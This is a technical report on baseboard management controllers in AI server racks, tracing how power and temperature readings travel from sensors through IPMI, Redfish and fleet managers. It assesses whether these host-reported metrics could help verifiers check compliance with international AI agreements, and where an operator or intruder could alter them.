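# Baseboard management controllers and the trustworthiness of data-center telemetry

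## What a baseboard management controller is and where AI verification meets it

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate processor on a server board that monitors and controls the server. It has its own network port and its own firmware, the permanently stored software that a device starts running when it gets power. Data-center staff use the BMC to check a machine's temperature, restart it or update it remotely. They need it most when the host, meaning the server's main processors and the operating system running on them, has stopped responding. Virtually every server product has a BMC, according to *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023), by engineers at Cloudflare, which runs a large server network.

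The servers that train and run large AI models also have BMCs, which measure how much power each server draws and how hot it runs. States that agreed to limit AI development would want to check on each other's data centers, and these measurements might help. Whether an outsider could rely on the measurements depends on how the BMCs work and who controls them.

### The controller as a piece of hardware

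*Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes one BMC. Lenovo and Cloudflare designed it and published the specification through the Open Compute Project, an industry consortium for data-center hardware. The BMC has traditionally sat on the motherboard, next to the main processors, but this design moves it to a small plug-in card. The chip is an ASPEED Technology AST2600, with 1 GB of working memory and 128 MB of flash memory, which keeps the firmware when the power is off. It runs OpenBMC, an open-source version of Linux for management controllers. The whole card uses less than 20 watts.

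The card has a 1-gigabit Ethernet port for the BMC's own traffic and runs on standby power, the small supply that a server provides even when the host is off. A BMC can therefore work on a server that is shut down but still plugged in, as SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* points out. The BMC also starts before the host. Nguyen and colleagues describe the sequence: power reaches the card, a security chip checks the BMC's firmware, and the BMC boots. The host typically cannot switch on until the BMC allows it.

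Slow serial lines connect the card to the server's power supplies, voltage regulators, drive bays and memory modules, and an optional line carries data on the health of the main processors. The card also has two temperature sensors of its own. USB and PCI Express, the faster links that ordinary peripherals use, connect the BMC to the host. Another connection lets the BMC reprogram certain chips on the motherboard and reach the main processor's debugging functions, so the BMC can change the equipment it measures.

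An administrator can control much of a server through its BMC. NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray*, which covers the servers in one of the company's current AI racks, lists commands to shut the host down in an orderly way, cut its power at once, or simulate unplugging the power cord. (Redfish is the web-based standard for communicating with a BMC.) The same interface can install new firmware, clear the event log and open a text console to the host, even if the operating system is not running. The Argus card adds control of cooling, a remote keyboard and screen, and "virtual media", which lets the host use a disk image from elsewhere on the network as if it were a plugged-in drive. If the BMC does not recognize the board it is attached to, it falls back to a minimal configuration and runs the fans at 80%. For NVIDIA's DGX B300 server, *Redfish APIs Support* also lists power capping,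 which limits how much power the machine may draw.

US security agencies pay attention to BMCs because of these powers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) describes BMCs as trusted components, and the National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that intruders could use BMC firmware to control a server remotely while bypassing ordinary security tools.

### In-band and out-of-band access

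Server readings are available either in-band, through the host's operating system, or out-of-band, through the BMC, which does not need that operating system.

If a server's operating system crashes, the in-band monitoring tools that run on it stop too. One of these is nvidia-smi, which Lenovo's *Management options* lists as the way to monitor and manage NVIDIA GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The BMC has its own processor, memory and network port, so it keeps reading the sensors wired to it. An administrator in another city can still check the temperature and, if the board is overheating, switch the machine off.

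The two routes are less separate than this example suggests. *Out-of-band telemetry on Arm Neoverse based servers*, by El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis, describes a prototype that the chip designer Arm built with Insyde Software on a simulated server. A small control processor on the main processor chip sends the same readings from the chip's sensors to the operating system and, through a second control processor, to the BMC. If the in-band and out-of-band temperatures match, an outsider has some evidence that nobody altered the figure on just one route, but no evidence that the sensor or the first control processor is reliable, because both figures come from them. The platform's owner also decides which readings take both routes and which go only to the operating system, so an outsider can compare only the readings that the owner sends by both.

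### The controllers in an AI server rack

An ordinary server may have a single BMC, but a rack built for AI has dozens of controllers, because manufacturers now sell the whole rack as one system and most of its parts need their own management. NVIDIA's DGX GB200 user guide (2025) describes a rack of 72 GPUs that consumes about 120 kW and is built from flat trays and shelves that slide into place.

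| Part of the rack | Number | Function | Management controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 18 | Holds two main processors and four GPUs, and runs an operating system | Host BMC, a separate HMC, and a BMC for each of two BlueField network cards |
| NVLink switch tray | 9 | Carries data between the GPUs | Switch BMC |
| Power shelf | 8 | Converts the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts | Power management controller |
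| Management switch | 2 | Connects the BMCs to the management network | The switch's own operating system |

The Host Management Controller (HMC) manages the board that carries the GPUs. It is a separate component with its own firmware, which NVIDIA (2026) lists separately from the BMC's in the release notes for the next generation, the GB300. NVIDIA's instructions for restarting the HMC or clearing its log all use the BMC's network address, so an administrator who follows them reaches the HMC through the host BMC. The BlueField cards, which handle storage and management traffic, have controllers that can switch power and monitor voltage and current, according to NVIDIA's documentation.

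In the switch trays, the BMC reads temperature and leak sensors. NVIDIA's manual for this controller requires the BMC and the tray's main processor to each keep working while the other restarts. They communicate over an internal USB link.

Each power shelf holds six 5.5 kW power supplies, for a total of 33 kW. HPE, which sells racks of the same family, lists one management controller per shelf. Eight shelves could supply 264 kW, more than twice what the rack needs, so the rack can keep running if half of them fail. The shelves also give anyone checking power use a second measurement, because the power they deliver should roughly equal the consumption that the trays and switches report.

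With one controller per shelf, and leaving out the two management switches, the table adds up to 89 management controllers for 72 GPUs. These controllers share a network, so they are not fully separate sources of evidence. NVIDIA's guide calls the network "ipminet", after IPMI, the older standard for communicating with BMCs. The network gives the rack's head node (the server from which staff run the cluster) and a program called Base Command Manager access to the out-of-band interfaces of everything in the rack, including power shelves and switches. Base Command Manager is a fleet manager, which is central software that collects readings from many BMCs and sends them commands and firmware. The management plane consists of all the BMCs in a fleet, the network that joins them and the software that commands them.

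A BMC sends readings and receives commands over the same interface. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* explains that the company's power-management software, DPS, uses one connection to the BMC both to collect power-consumption data and to set power limits for GPUs, processors and memory. This is useful to operators, who have to keep a data center's total power draw within its supply capacity.

The layout has changed little in newer racks. Lenovo's *Rack front view* shows the GB300 version with the same numbers of compute and switch trays, six or eight power shelves, and two management switches that provide dedicated out-of-band connections. According to GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the latest generation, Vera Rubin, also has 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and two out-of-band switches, but only four power shelves, which are much larger at 110 kW each.

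Cooling has changed more, and this affects which readings are useful. In a GB200 compute tray, liquid cools the main processors and GPUs, while fans cool only the remaining parts. Fan speed is therefore a poor indicator of how hard the tray is working, although it is a good one for older air-cooled servers. GIGABYTE lists the Vera Rubin tray as entirely liquid-cooled, so fan speed is of little or no use there, but power and temperature readings are still useful.

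### What a verifier would want from these readings

An agreement on AI might require developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely. The prover is the party that operates the data center and claims to follow the rules. The verifier checks that claim. The two could be rival states, and the verifier has to allow for a prover that is determined to cheat.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, divides the verifier's work into two tasks. The first is to check declared computing, the work that the prover reports, to confirm that the reported models and outputs were produced as the prover claims and have the properties the rules require. The second is to make sure that there is no undeclared computing, whether in data centers the verifier knows about or in hidden ones.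 The paper covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

Power readings are most useful for detecting undeclared computing in a known data center. A chip draws current whenever it calculates, and nearly all of the energy ends up as heat. The verifier can use power readings to estimate how much computing took place and compare that with what the prover declared. At the GB200's figures, 2,000 GPUs fill about 28 racks and draw more than 3 megawatts when busy. A prover that had declared those racks idle would have trouble explaining such a load. Temperature readings provide a second sign of the same activity because, other things being equal, coolant is warmer when it flows out of a busy tray than out of an idle one.

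Neither reading identifies the program, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one can draw the same power on the same chips. A verifier would need other evidence to tell them apart. The comparison also requires a good prediction of how much power the declared work should have used, and Baker and colleagues list that prediction as an open research problem.

Their proposal relies on external sensors, such as power meters, which someone would still have to manufacture, vet and install. BMC readings are attractive by comparison because the equipment is already in place and the operator already collects the data. The drawback is that the operator is the prover. A host-reported metric is any measurement that reaches an outsider through hardware or software the data center's operator administers, including the BMC. Despite its name, the term covers out-of-band readings as well as in-band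 ones. It excludes readings from a meter that the verifier installed and alone controls.

Most security advice on BMCs is meant to protect against intruders, who must break in before they can do harm. A dishonest prover already has the passwords and chooses which firmware to install. Intruders are still a concern, because a third party that took over the management plane could mislead both an honest prover and the verifier.

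Suppose the verifier receives three agreeing figures for one rack: GPU power from nvidia-smi, tray power from the BMCs and total output from the power shelves. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being false, and falsifying one gave no help with the others, the chance that all three were false would be one in a thousand. If a single party could rewrite all three at once (a common-mode failure), the chance could be as high as one in ten, and the second and third figures would add nothing. The real chance must lie between these extremes, and it depends on the path each reading takes and on what a party that controls the management plane can change along the way.

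## How a reading travels from a sensor to a fleet dashboard

A sensor reading passes through several devices and programs before it appears on a data-center dashboard. Two readings from one compute tray, its power draw and the temperature of the air entering it, illustrate the route. Suppose the true values are 7,015 W, close to one tray's share of a busy 120 kW rack, and 28.2 °C. Each reading reaches the dashboard in seven hops.

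| Hop | Where the reading is | What happens to the value | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor or power supply | A circuit turns a physical quantity into a number | Nothing |
| 2 | Board bus | The bus carries the number to the BMC | Check bytes, against accidental errors |
| 3 | BMC firmware | The firmware scales and names the value, and may average it | At most, a check on the firmware itself |
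| 4 | IPMI or Redfish interface | The BMC packs the value into one byte (IPMI) or writes it as text (Redfish) | User login |
| 5 | Management network | The value travels unchanged | Encryption, if the operator uses it |
| 6 | Fleet manager | Software converts, renames, selects and adds up values | User login |
| 7 | Stored record | A database keeps the value, sometimes as a longer average | Database permissions |

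This is the out-of-band route. *Accessing Onboard Server Sensors for Energy Efficiency in Data Centers* (Herrlin, 2021) compares three ways to monitor a server's power: an external meter, the operating system and the BMC. For most data centers, Herrlin prefers the server's own sensors to external ones because an operator can monitor hundreds of servers without buying measuring equipment. This recommendation assumes that the operator wants an accurate figure.

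### From the sensor to the BMC (hops 1 to 3)

Power is voltage multiplied by current. If the rack supplies the tray at 50 V and the tray draws 140.3 A, a sensor at the tray's input measures both and calculates 7,015 W. A server with its own power supplies can get the figure from them instead, but then the reader needs to know whether it is the power entering the supply or the power leaving it. Graphcore's *Sensor monitoring*, a manual for an AI machine with its own BMC, shows one supply taking in 292 W and delivering 288 W while the other is idle. The machine's "total_power" sensor reads 288 W, so in this example the total is the power delivered and excludes the supply's losses.

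Those losses grow with the load. ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, requires large single-output server supplies to be at least 90% to 96% efficient, depending on the load. A supply that just meets the standard takes in 4% to 11% more power than it delivers. A verifier who compared delivered power with the electricity entering the building would have to allow for that difference.

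To measure air temperature, a server uses a small component whose electrical properties change as the air warms or cools it, and a converter turns the resulting voltage into a count. According to Herrlin, every server has a sensor for its intake air because it needs one to control its cooling. Graphcore's machine has more than a hundred sensors, including some at the edges of the processor chips. The verifier can learn little from a reading labeled "temperature" without knowing where the sensor is.

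At hop 2 the number crosses the board, often on I2C, a two-wire bus that connects chips. The IPMI specification, which Intel (2015) published with Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell, defines a message format for controllers that share such a bus. Each message contains the sender's and receiver's addresses and two check bytes calculated from the rest of the message. If electrical noise changes a bit, the check bytes no longer match and the receiver can discard the message. The check bytes don't protect against a device that deliberately sends a false message, because it can calculate matching ones, and the format has no field for a signature.

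Newer boards can use the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), which carries management messages over I2C, PCI Express, USB and other links. A companion standard, the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM), defines what the messages mean. In the Arm prototype that El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis describe, the main processor's readings reach the BMC in two forms. The BMC reads individual temperatures, voltages and currents as numbers and can act on them, such as by raising an alert. It receives denser data, such as long series of samples, as files and forwards them without interpreting them. This avoids the rounding that later hops introduce, but the files still pass through the BMC.

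Firmware on the BMC takes over at hop 3. *OpenBMC platform telemetry* (Matuszczak, Rapkiewicz and Kowalski, 2019) proposes a design for OpenBMC in which the firmware collects readings from physical sensors through hwmon, the standard Linux interface for hardware monitoring, and a separate service assembles them into reports. Graphcore's BMC holds each value as a whole number with a scale. A temperature of 36.447 °C is held as 36,447 with a scale of −3, which means 36,447 × 10⁻³. The tray's intake air, at 28.2 °C, would be 28,200 with the same scale.

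The firmware also names each reading, and these names can be unintentionally misleading. Graphcore's software numbers the fans from 0 to 4, but the labels on the machine run from 1 to 5, so "fan 1" in a log is the fan labeled 2. The manual warns about this. The same machine's sensor names are also cut off after 16 characters when read over IPMI.

Some readings don't come from a physical sensor. IPMI includes an optional command that lets software, such as the host's boot firmware, set a sensor's value directly. This has a legitimate use for data that the BMC isn't wired to measure. The BMC accepts the number, and Intel does not require it to check that the number agrees with the sensor's alarm state. The sensor's description can include a flag showing that software may set the value, but the flag is optional.

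### The IPMI byte and its conversion (hop 4)

The first version of IPMI appeared on 16 September 1998 and version 2.0 on 12 February 2004. The latest corrections in the 2015 edition date from 21 April 2015.

When a program asks for a sensor's value over IPMI, the BMC replies with a single byte, a whole number from 0 to 255. The program then needs the sensor data record, a separate description that the BMC stores for each sensor, to turn the byte into watts or degrees. The conversion is:

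**y = L[(M·x + B·10^K1)·10^K2]**

- **x** is the byte, also called the raw reading.
- **M** is a whole-number multiplier that sets how much one step of the byte is worth.
- **B** is a whole-number offset, for scales that do not start at zero.
- **K1** is an exponent that places the decimal point in B.
- **K2** is an exponent that places the decimal point in the result.
- **L** is a function that corrects for a sensor whose output does not rise in a straight line. For a linear sensor, L leaves the value as it is.
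- **y** is the converted reading, in the unit that the record specifies.

In a post to a developers' mailing list, a Google engineer explains that the scaling exists because IPMI allows only one byte for the reading (Shaffer, 2019, *Sensor value calculation formula*). He was answering a question, posted under the same title, that listed the size of each field (Deng, 2019). M and B have 10 bits each and range from −512 to 511, while each exponent has 4 bits and ranges from −8 to 7.

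For the tray's power, the illustrative coefficients are M = 40, B = 0 and K2 = 0, and L leaves the value unchanged. K1 has no effect because B is zero. The true 7,015 W corresponds to 175.4 steps of 40 W, so the BMC sends 175. The receiving program calculates 40 × 175 = 7,000 W. On this scale, one byte covers 0 to 10,200 W in steps of 40 W, so the extra 15 W is lost.

The temperature needs an offset because its scale should extend below freezing. With M = 5, B = −4, K1 = 2 and K2 = −1, the byte covers −40 °C to 87.5 °C in half-degree steps. The BMC sends 136 for air at 28.2 °C, and the program calculates (5 × 136 − 400) × 0.1 = 28.0 °C.

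The coefficients also come from the BMC, so a verifier who receives them has to trust the BMC for the scale. If the record gave M as 20, the same byte would mean 3,500 W, and the verifier could not tell from the byte which multiplier was right. IPMI's designers made the scale easy to change so that, as Intel explains, a manufacturer can use one type of converter to measure voltage in one product and current in another by editing the sensor record. Sensors with changing conversion factors depend on the BMC even more, because the program has to request new factors for every reading.

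Asking for the raw byte does not bring a verifier much closer to the hardware either. The OpenBMC code that Deng quoted calculates the byte by applying the formula in reverse to a value the firmware already holds. "Raw" here describes the format of the reply, and the sensor may never have produced the number 175.

The reply also doesn't include the time of measurement. IPMI allows the BMC to take a new reading when the request arrives or return a stored one that it updates periodically. A flag can indicate that no valid reading is available yet, which happens with fans because the BMC may need several seconds to count their revolutions. If the flag isn't set, a program has only the time it received the reply and has to treat the measurement as recent.

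### Redfish sensors and metric reports (hop 4)

DMTF, the industry association that maintains Redfish, released the first version in 2015. Redfish removes the one-byte limit. A BMC can send 7015 as a decimal number in a field called PowerConsumedWatts, and the program needs no multiplier to read it. However, a sensor's description may include a calibration offset that the program has to add.

Redfish arranges its data like a set of linked web pages, in a structured text format called JSON. One branch describes each "chassis", meaning a physical unit such as a server or tray. DMTF's *Telemetry Service*, a worked example of the data a BMC might publish, includes several trays, each with its own power and temperature pages. Manufacturers add to this structure; for example, Intel (2024) includes a page of sensor history in the Redfish interface of its OpenBMC-based servers.

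A separate branch, the telemetry service, helps with collecting many readings at once. DMTF's *Redfish Telemetry White Paper* (2022) divides it into four kinds of entry:

| Entry | Purpose | Example for the compute tray |
|---|---|---|
| Metric definition | Describes a reading | Power is in watts, accurate to within 5%, and updated every 10 seconds |
| Metric report definition | Sets what to report and when | Report the tray's power every minute |
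| Metric report | Contains the resulting values | 7,015 W at 14:05 |
| Trigger | Sets a threshold and a response | Send an alert above 9,000 W |

The metric definition would be especially useful to a verifier because it can state whether a value comes from a physical sensor, a digital counter or a calculation. A "calculated" metric has a published formula, so an outsider with the inputs can repeat the arithmetic. A "synthesized" metric also comes from other metrics, but its formula is not specified. In DMTF's example, the average power is calculated from the tray's power readings, and the temperature of the outgoing air is derived from other metrics. If a manufacturer used the power reading to estimate that temperature, a match between the two would not be evidence that the power reading was correct.

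A manufacturer can leave out the definition of any metric, and the BMC that supplies a reading also supplies the statement of its accuracy. An operator who trusts the equipment can use the stated 5% as a specification, but one who doubts the BMC would need to test the sensor against a separate instrument.

A fleet manager can get Redfish readings by polling or by subscription. With polling, it requests a value from each BMC at regular intervals. With a subscription, it registers an address once, and the BMC sends reports there on a schedule or when a value changes. According to HPE's *The Redfish® telemetry service*, a BMC can store its reports locally, send them, or do both, although not every server has the service. Dell lets administrators choose which metrics and settings each report contains.

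Subscription is more efficient than polling in a large fleet. *Redfish Telemetry Streaming and Reporting Proposal* (Autor, 2024), an HPE engineer's workshop presentation to DMTF members and others, describes continuous polling as inefficient. It also notes that most products support only reports defined by their own vendor, which other vendors' software cannot easily use.

Polling lets a verifier choose when to ask for readings and notice if no answer comes. A subscriber who has asked for reports only when power changes cannot easily tell a steady load from a service that has stopped sending. An administrator can stop the reports through an ordinary setting, by turning off the BMC's event service and leaving telemetry on. DMTF specifies that the BMC then keeps updating its reports but no longer sends them. Triggers give the recipient even less information, because the BMC compares the readings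 with the threshold itself and the individual values never leave the server.

### How GPU readings reach the BMC

Readings from GPUs can pass through more than one controller at hop 3. In the simpler case of Graphcore's machine, a single BMC lists the temperatures and voltages of all four AI processors alongside those of the fans and power supplies.

In NVIDIA's GB200 compute tray, administrators reach the GPU board's Host Management Controller (HMC) through the host BMC. This implies that a GPU's temperature reading goes from the GPU to the HMC, then to the host BMC, and then to the management network. Hop 3 therefore has two stages, each with its own firmware.

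The extra controller does not provide an independent measurement. If the host BMC passes on what it receives from the HMC, a wrong reading caused by the HMC's firmware reaches the fleet manager unchanged, and an error in the host BMC's firmware can alter a reading that was correct when it left the HMC. A program on the host can bypass both controllers by using NVML, NVIDIA's in-band library for reading its GPUs, but it then depends on the host's software.

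### What encryption protects (hop 5)

Redfish uses HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody else on the management network can read the value, and lets the recipient detect any change made in transit. If the recipient also checks the BMC's certificate, it can confirm which device it is connected to. IPMI has its own login and encryption, which have well-documented weaknesses.

These protections apply only to hop 5, not to the earlier hops. Suppose a faulty sensor gives 5,000 W when the tray is drawing 7,015 W. HTTPS will deliver the 5,000 W reading confidentially and unaltered, so the recipient can be certain about what the BMC sent and still be wrong about the tray's power draw by 2,015 W.

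Even the identity check is optional in practice. Graphcore's example commands for reading sensors over HTTPS turn off certificate checking. Manuals often do this because a new BMC may not yet have a certificate that other computers recognize. The connection is still encrypted, but the program will accept any device that answers at that address.

Signing the reading itself would give stronger protection, but how much stronger would depend on where it was signed. If the BMC signed each reading at hop 3, a verifier could confirm months later that the stored figure had come from that BMC, without having to trust hops 4 to 7. The signature would not cover the sensor or the bus. Signing inside the sensor, at hop 1, would cover the whole electronic route, provided that the operator could not use the signing key. The verifier would still have to inspect the installation, because a sensor that works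 correctly may be measuring the wrong cable.

### Sampling rates and accuracy

Redfish leaves the sampling rate to the manufacturer, who can state it in the metric definition. ENERGY STAR is a better guide to typical practice, because servers with its label must measure power and intake temperature at least once every 10 seconds. For power, they must also keep a rolling average over no more than 30 seconds. At one sample every 10 seconds, a machine with a hundred sensors produces 864,000 readings a day, which helps explain why fleet managers collect only some of them.

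The standard requires power readings to be within 5% of the true value, but it never requires accuracy better than 10 W for each power supply. Intake temperature readings must be within 2 °C. The standard excludes servers that ship with built-in accelerators, so it does not bind the manufacturers of AI racks, but it shows what buyers expect of ordinary equipment. The accuracy figures usually come from a component's datasheet, or from the manufacturer's own declaration if no datasheet gives them.

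A 5% sensor error on the tray is about 350 W, so it matters more than the rounding from single-byte readings, which moves in 40 W steps in the IPMI example. Across 18 trays with unrelated errors of this size, many would cancel out, leaving roughly 1,500 W of uncertainty in the total. If every tray had the same calibration fault, the errors would add up to 6,300 W, almost as much as one busy tray draws.

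Averaging also hides how power changes within each interval. A program that repeatedly drew 10,000 W for 10 seconds and then 4,000 W for 20 seconds would appear in a 30-second average as a constant 6,000 W. The average gives the correct amount of energy, which a verifier needs to estimate how much computing took place over several months. It would be much less useful to a verifier trying to recognize a type of program from the way its power use rises and falls.

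The fleet manager's collection schedule can also create gaps. If the manager collects a 30-second average once a minute, the stored data omit half of each minute. Random gaps matter little over months of data, but the operator knows the fixed schedule and can predict when its gaps will fall.

### The fleet manager and the stored record (hops 6 and 7)

The fleet manager has to make readings from different manufacturers' BMCs comparable. It applies the conversion formula to IPMI bytes, matches each manufacturer's sensor names to its own names, and adds up the trays' readings to get a figure for the rack. In the Arm prototype, a program called the OpenTelemetry Collector decodes the files that the BMC has forwarded and sends the results to a database, and Grafana graphs them.

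The fleet manager must also match each BMC to its machine. Herrlin notes that management software can scan the network and add the servers it finds automatically, which saves staff a lot of work. The link between a network address and a position in the rack then exists only in the operator's records. If someone swaps two entries by mistake, the rack's total stays correct, but each tray is shown with the other's readings, so a busy tray can appear idle.

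At hop 7, the database may keep only averages of older data to save space. If a tray ran at 7,000 W for 45 minutes and at 1,000 W for 15, its hourly average is 5,500 W, although it never ran at that level. A month later, a verifier could calculate the energy used but could not find the 15 minutes when the tray was nearly idle.

The BMC keeps a system event log, which can help with checking telemetry. The log records events such as a temperature crossing a threshold, usually with a timestamp that the BMC adds automatically. Intel specifies commands to set the log's clock and to clear the log, and the BMC reports when someone last erased an entry. An erasure is a reason to ask questions but does not prove misconduct, because an honest operator may clear a full log as routine maintenance.

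HTTPS no longer protects the reading at this stage, because the fleet manager decrypts each message when it arrives. The database typically holds only a machine's name, a time and a number, and anyone with write access can change all three. To trace the tray's 7,000 W back towards the sensor, a verifier would need the BMC's original reply, the coefficients in use at the time and the list that matches addresses to machines, all of which the operator holds.

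## What the controllers of one fleet have in common

The 2,000 GPUs in the earlier example fill 28 racks, which contain 504 compute trays and 2,492 management controllers (89 per rack). Someone who wanted to falsify the fleet's power readings would find it easier to take over something all the controllers depend on than to take over each one separately. The controllers of one fleet often have the same make of chip, the same firmware and the same passwords, and usually take commands from the same software.

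### Shared control points

A shared control point is a component that lets whoever controls it change the readings of many machines without taking over anything else. They can still rely on staff and equipment to carry on as normal, for example by installing updates on schedule. A fleet manager that stores every tray's readings is a clear example, because someone who controls it can rewrite the figures for all 504 trays without touching a BMC.

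A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops many others from working. *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (Allen, Jacobsen, Roman and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happens in supercomputers like those at US national laboratories. A few "service nodes" check logins, keep logs and supply the software that the other machines start from, and if one fails, part or all of the cluster can fail too. Staff soon notice such a failure. A fleet manager that crashes also leaves a gap in the record that a verifier can see, but a fleet manager under an intruder's control can keep producing plausible figures.

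Outages and takeovers also need different remedies. Allen and colleagues recommend running several copies of each service, so that the service stays available when one copy fails. This prevents outages, but it doesn't prevent a takeover if the same administrator controls all the copies, and it gives an intruder more machines to try. They also suggest that one set of services could support several clusters, which would let a single takeover affect more machines.

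A shared weakness is a flaw that many machines have, such as a firmware bug. The attacker still has to exploit it on each machine. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable BMCs exposed to the internet. Software can automate attacks on all of them, but each attack is another chance to fail or be noticed. The operator can also patch a shared weakness, but it usually can't remove its control points because it needs them to run the fleet.

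The table shows how far one compromise could spread in the 28-rack fleet if the compute trays are identical and each rack has its own section of the management network.

| Shared element | What one compromise could reach | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| BMC chip supplier | Every controller with a chip made after the tampering | A second chip supplier |
| Firmware code base | Every controller running the code, such as all 504 host BMCs | Outside review, or separately written firmware |
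| Firmware signing key | Every controller that trusts the key, once altered firmware is delivered | A separate key for each product |
| Administrator credentials | Every controller that accepts the login | A different password for each controller |
| Management network | The 89 controllers in one rack | Smaller network sections and certificate checks |
| Fleet manager | All 2,492 controllers and their stored readings | Several fleet managers with separate administrators |

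### The chip supplier

ASPEED, the Taiwanese company that designed the chip on the Argus card, dominates the market for BMC chips. Taipei Times (2024) put its share of the world market at 70%. Zonebourse's *Aspeed*, a profile on a French investment site, puts it above 70% and names Nuvoton of Taiwan and Renesas of Japan as the main competitors. Neither source identifies who produced its figure, so both are only rough guides. ASPEED Technology (2026) calls itself the world's number one BMC supplier and says it strengthened this position in 2016 by buying Broadcom's BMC business.

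Competitors are growing too. Nuvoton expects its BMC business to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026, partly through new cloud-computing customers (Liu, 2026, *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join*). Demand for BMCs is rising across the market, so this doesn't necessarily mean ASPEED's share will fall. ASPEED told the Taipei Times that a GB200 rack uses 87 BMCs, compared with 12 in a rack built around NVIDIA's older H100 chips. Zonebourse counts 81, which matches the 89 controllers counted earlier minus the eight in the power shelves. By May 2026, a headline in *News tagged BMC*, from the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, gave a figure of 120 per rack.

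Buyers have more choice of server manufacturer than of BMC chip. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the market-research firm IDC, report that contract manufacturers selling directly to customers earned 50.2% of server revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from 64.1% a year earlier, as branded manufacturers won more AI business. Buying from several manufacturers does little to diversify the chips. If each of four manufacturers independently had a 70% chance of choosing ASPEED, there would be a 92% chance that at least two used its chips.

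ASPEED is a shared control point only for future machines, since someone who tampered with its designs could affect every chip made afterwards but not the chips already in the 28 racks. They would also struggle to falsify a particular reading, because the firmware determines which input measures the tray's power and which measures a fan, and these assignments differ between servers. An accidental design flaw would be a shared weakness, and it might last because a firmware update cannot replace a chip.

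Controllers can also share security features. At a trade fair in June 2026, ASPEED Technology (2026) displayed a range of products that all use Caliptra 2.x, including its new AST2700 BMC. Caliptra is a design for a root of trust, a small component that is assumed to behave correctly and where the checks on all other firmware begin. It should make altered firmware harder to install, but a flaw in Caliptra could affect the whole range.

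### The firmware and its signing key

Many server manufacturers license BMC firmware instead of writing their own. A leading supplier is AMI, which sells MegaRAC. The evidence for its reach is a list of customers, not a market share. According to SecurityWeek, AMI's BMC technology is in millions of devices, including some from ASRock, ASUS, Arm, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Inspur, Lenovo, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. The Stack adds Blackcore, NetApp and Siemens in its report that attackers had exploited a flaw in AMI's firmware.

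These lists don't show how many of each company's servers use the firmware, and a flaw may affect only some versions. Eclypsium had confirmed servers from only four brands as having the flaw that SecurityWeek describes. But AMI's firmware does run on AI servers. AMI supplied MegaRAC for GIGABYTE machines built around NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips.

An operator that avoids AMI's firmware may still run some of the same code as AMI's customers. AMI based its newer firmware, MegaRAC OneTree, on OpenBMC, according to its *Elevating Server Management Software for Gen-AI Infrastructure*. The Argus card also runs OpenBMC, so a bug in the shared code could affect both. Anyone, including a verifier, can inspect the open-source part, but a manufacturer's additions may be private.

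An AMI executive told DIGITIMES that cloud providers want servers from different contract manufacturers to have the same firmware base because this makes testing, maintenance and deployment more consistent. AMI's *The $7 Trillion Control Problem* argues that AI data centers need unified BMC firmware, partly because fragmented systems leave security gaps. AMI sells such firmware, but the argument has some merit. With one code base, an operator can prepare a single fix for a flaw rather than potentially having to wait for several suppliers. A verifier would also have less code to inspect, although any bug it missed would be on every server.

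Manufacturers can sign firmware with a secret key so that BMCs reject any version without a valid signature. A thief who stole the key could sign altered firmware but would still need a way to install it, so the key alone is not a shared control point. With control of the fleet manager as well, the thief could replace the firmware on every BMC that accepts the key's signatures. If the manufacturer used one key for both the host BMCs and the HMCs in the 28 racks, the thief could target 1,008 controllers instead of 504.

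### Credentials and the management network

If all 2,492 controllers accept the same administrator password, a single leak exposes all of them. Giving each controller its own password limits the damage from one leak, but staff then have to store 2,492 passwords somewhere, often in the fleet manager. The alternative is to have a central directory check every login, one of the services Allen and colleagues found on service nodes. In both cases, whoever controls the central system can log in to every controller.

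An intruder with an administrator's login can stop telemetry reports or lower a server's power limit, but cannot always falsify readings. If the BMC accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer and does not let software set its sensor values, falsifying readings also requires a flaw in the firmware or the signing key. A password shared across a fleet's BMCs would therefore let an intruder withhold readings in most fleets, but falsify them only in fleets without these protections.

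An intruder can use the management network to move from one BMC to others. According to SecurityWeek, Eclypsium warned that an attacker might send commands to every other BMC on the same network segment and make the machines restart continually. Staff would almost certainly notice the restarts, but an attacker might use the same access to change readings less conspicuously. Separating the racks on the network would confine an intruder in one rack to 89 controllers, unless the intruder could get into the fleet manager, which has to communicate with every controller.

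Controlling the network equipment is less useful for falsifying readings. An intruder who controls a switch can block readings, but if the BMCs use HTTPS, the intruder can replace them with false ones only when the fleet manager doesn't check certificates.

### The fleet manager

The fleet manager can affect more readings than any other element because it both receives data and sends commands. It needs a login and a network connection for every BMC to do either.

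Someone who controls the fleet manager can change readings by editing them after they arrive, which requires no firmware or signing key. The BMCs still report the original values, so a verifier who could query them directly might notice the difference. An attacker could also use the fleet manager's access to change the BMCs themselves, in which case a direct query could return the false values too. This is harder than editing the readings, especially if the BMCs accept only signed firmware.

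Some companies sell several of the elements in the table. AMI's *Solutions for Data Centers* lists MegaRAC to control servers, Data Center Manager to collect telemetry, and Meridian to manage firmware. An operator that buys all three may run the software on its own machines, so the purchase alone does not give AMI control of the readings. But an attacker who could insert code into AMI's updates might reach both the BMCs and the program that collects their data, which would make a comparison between the two weaker evidence.

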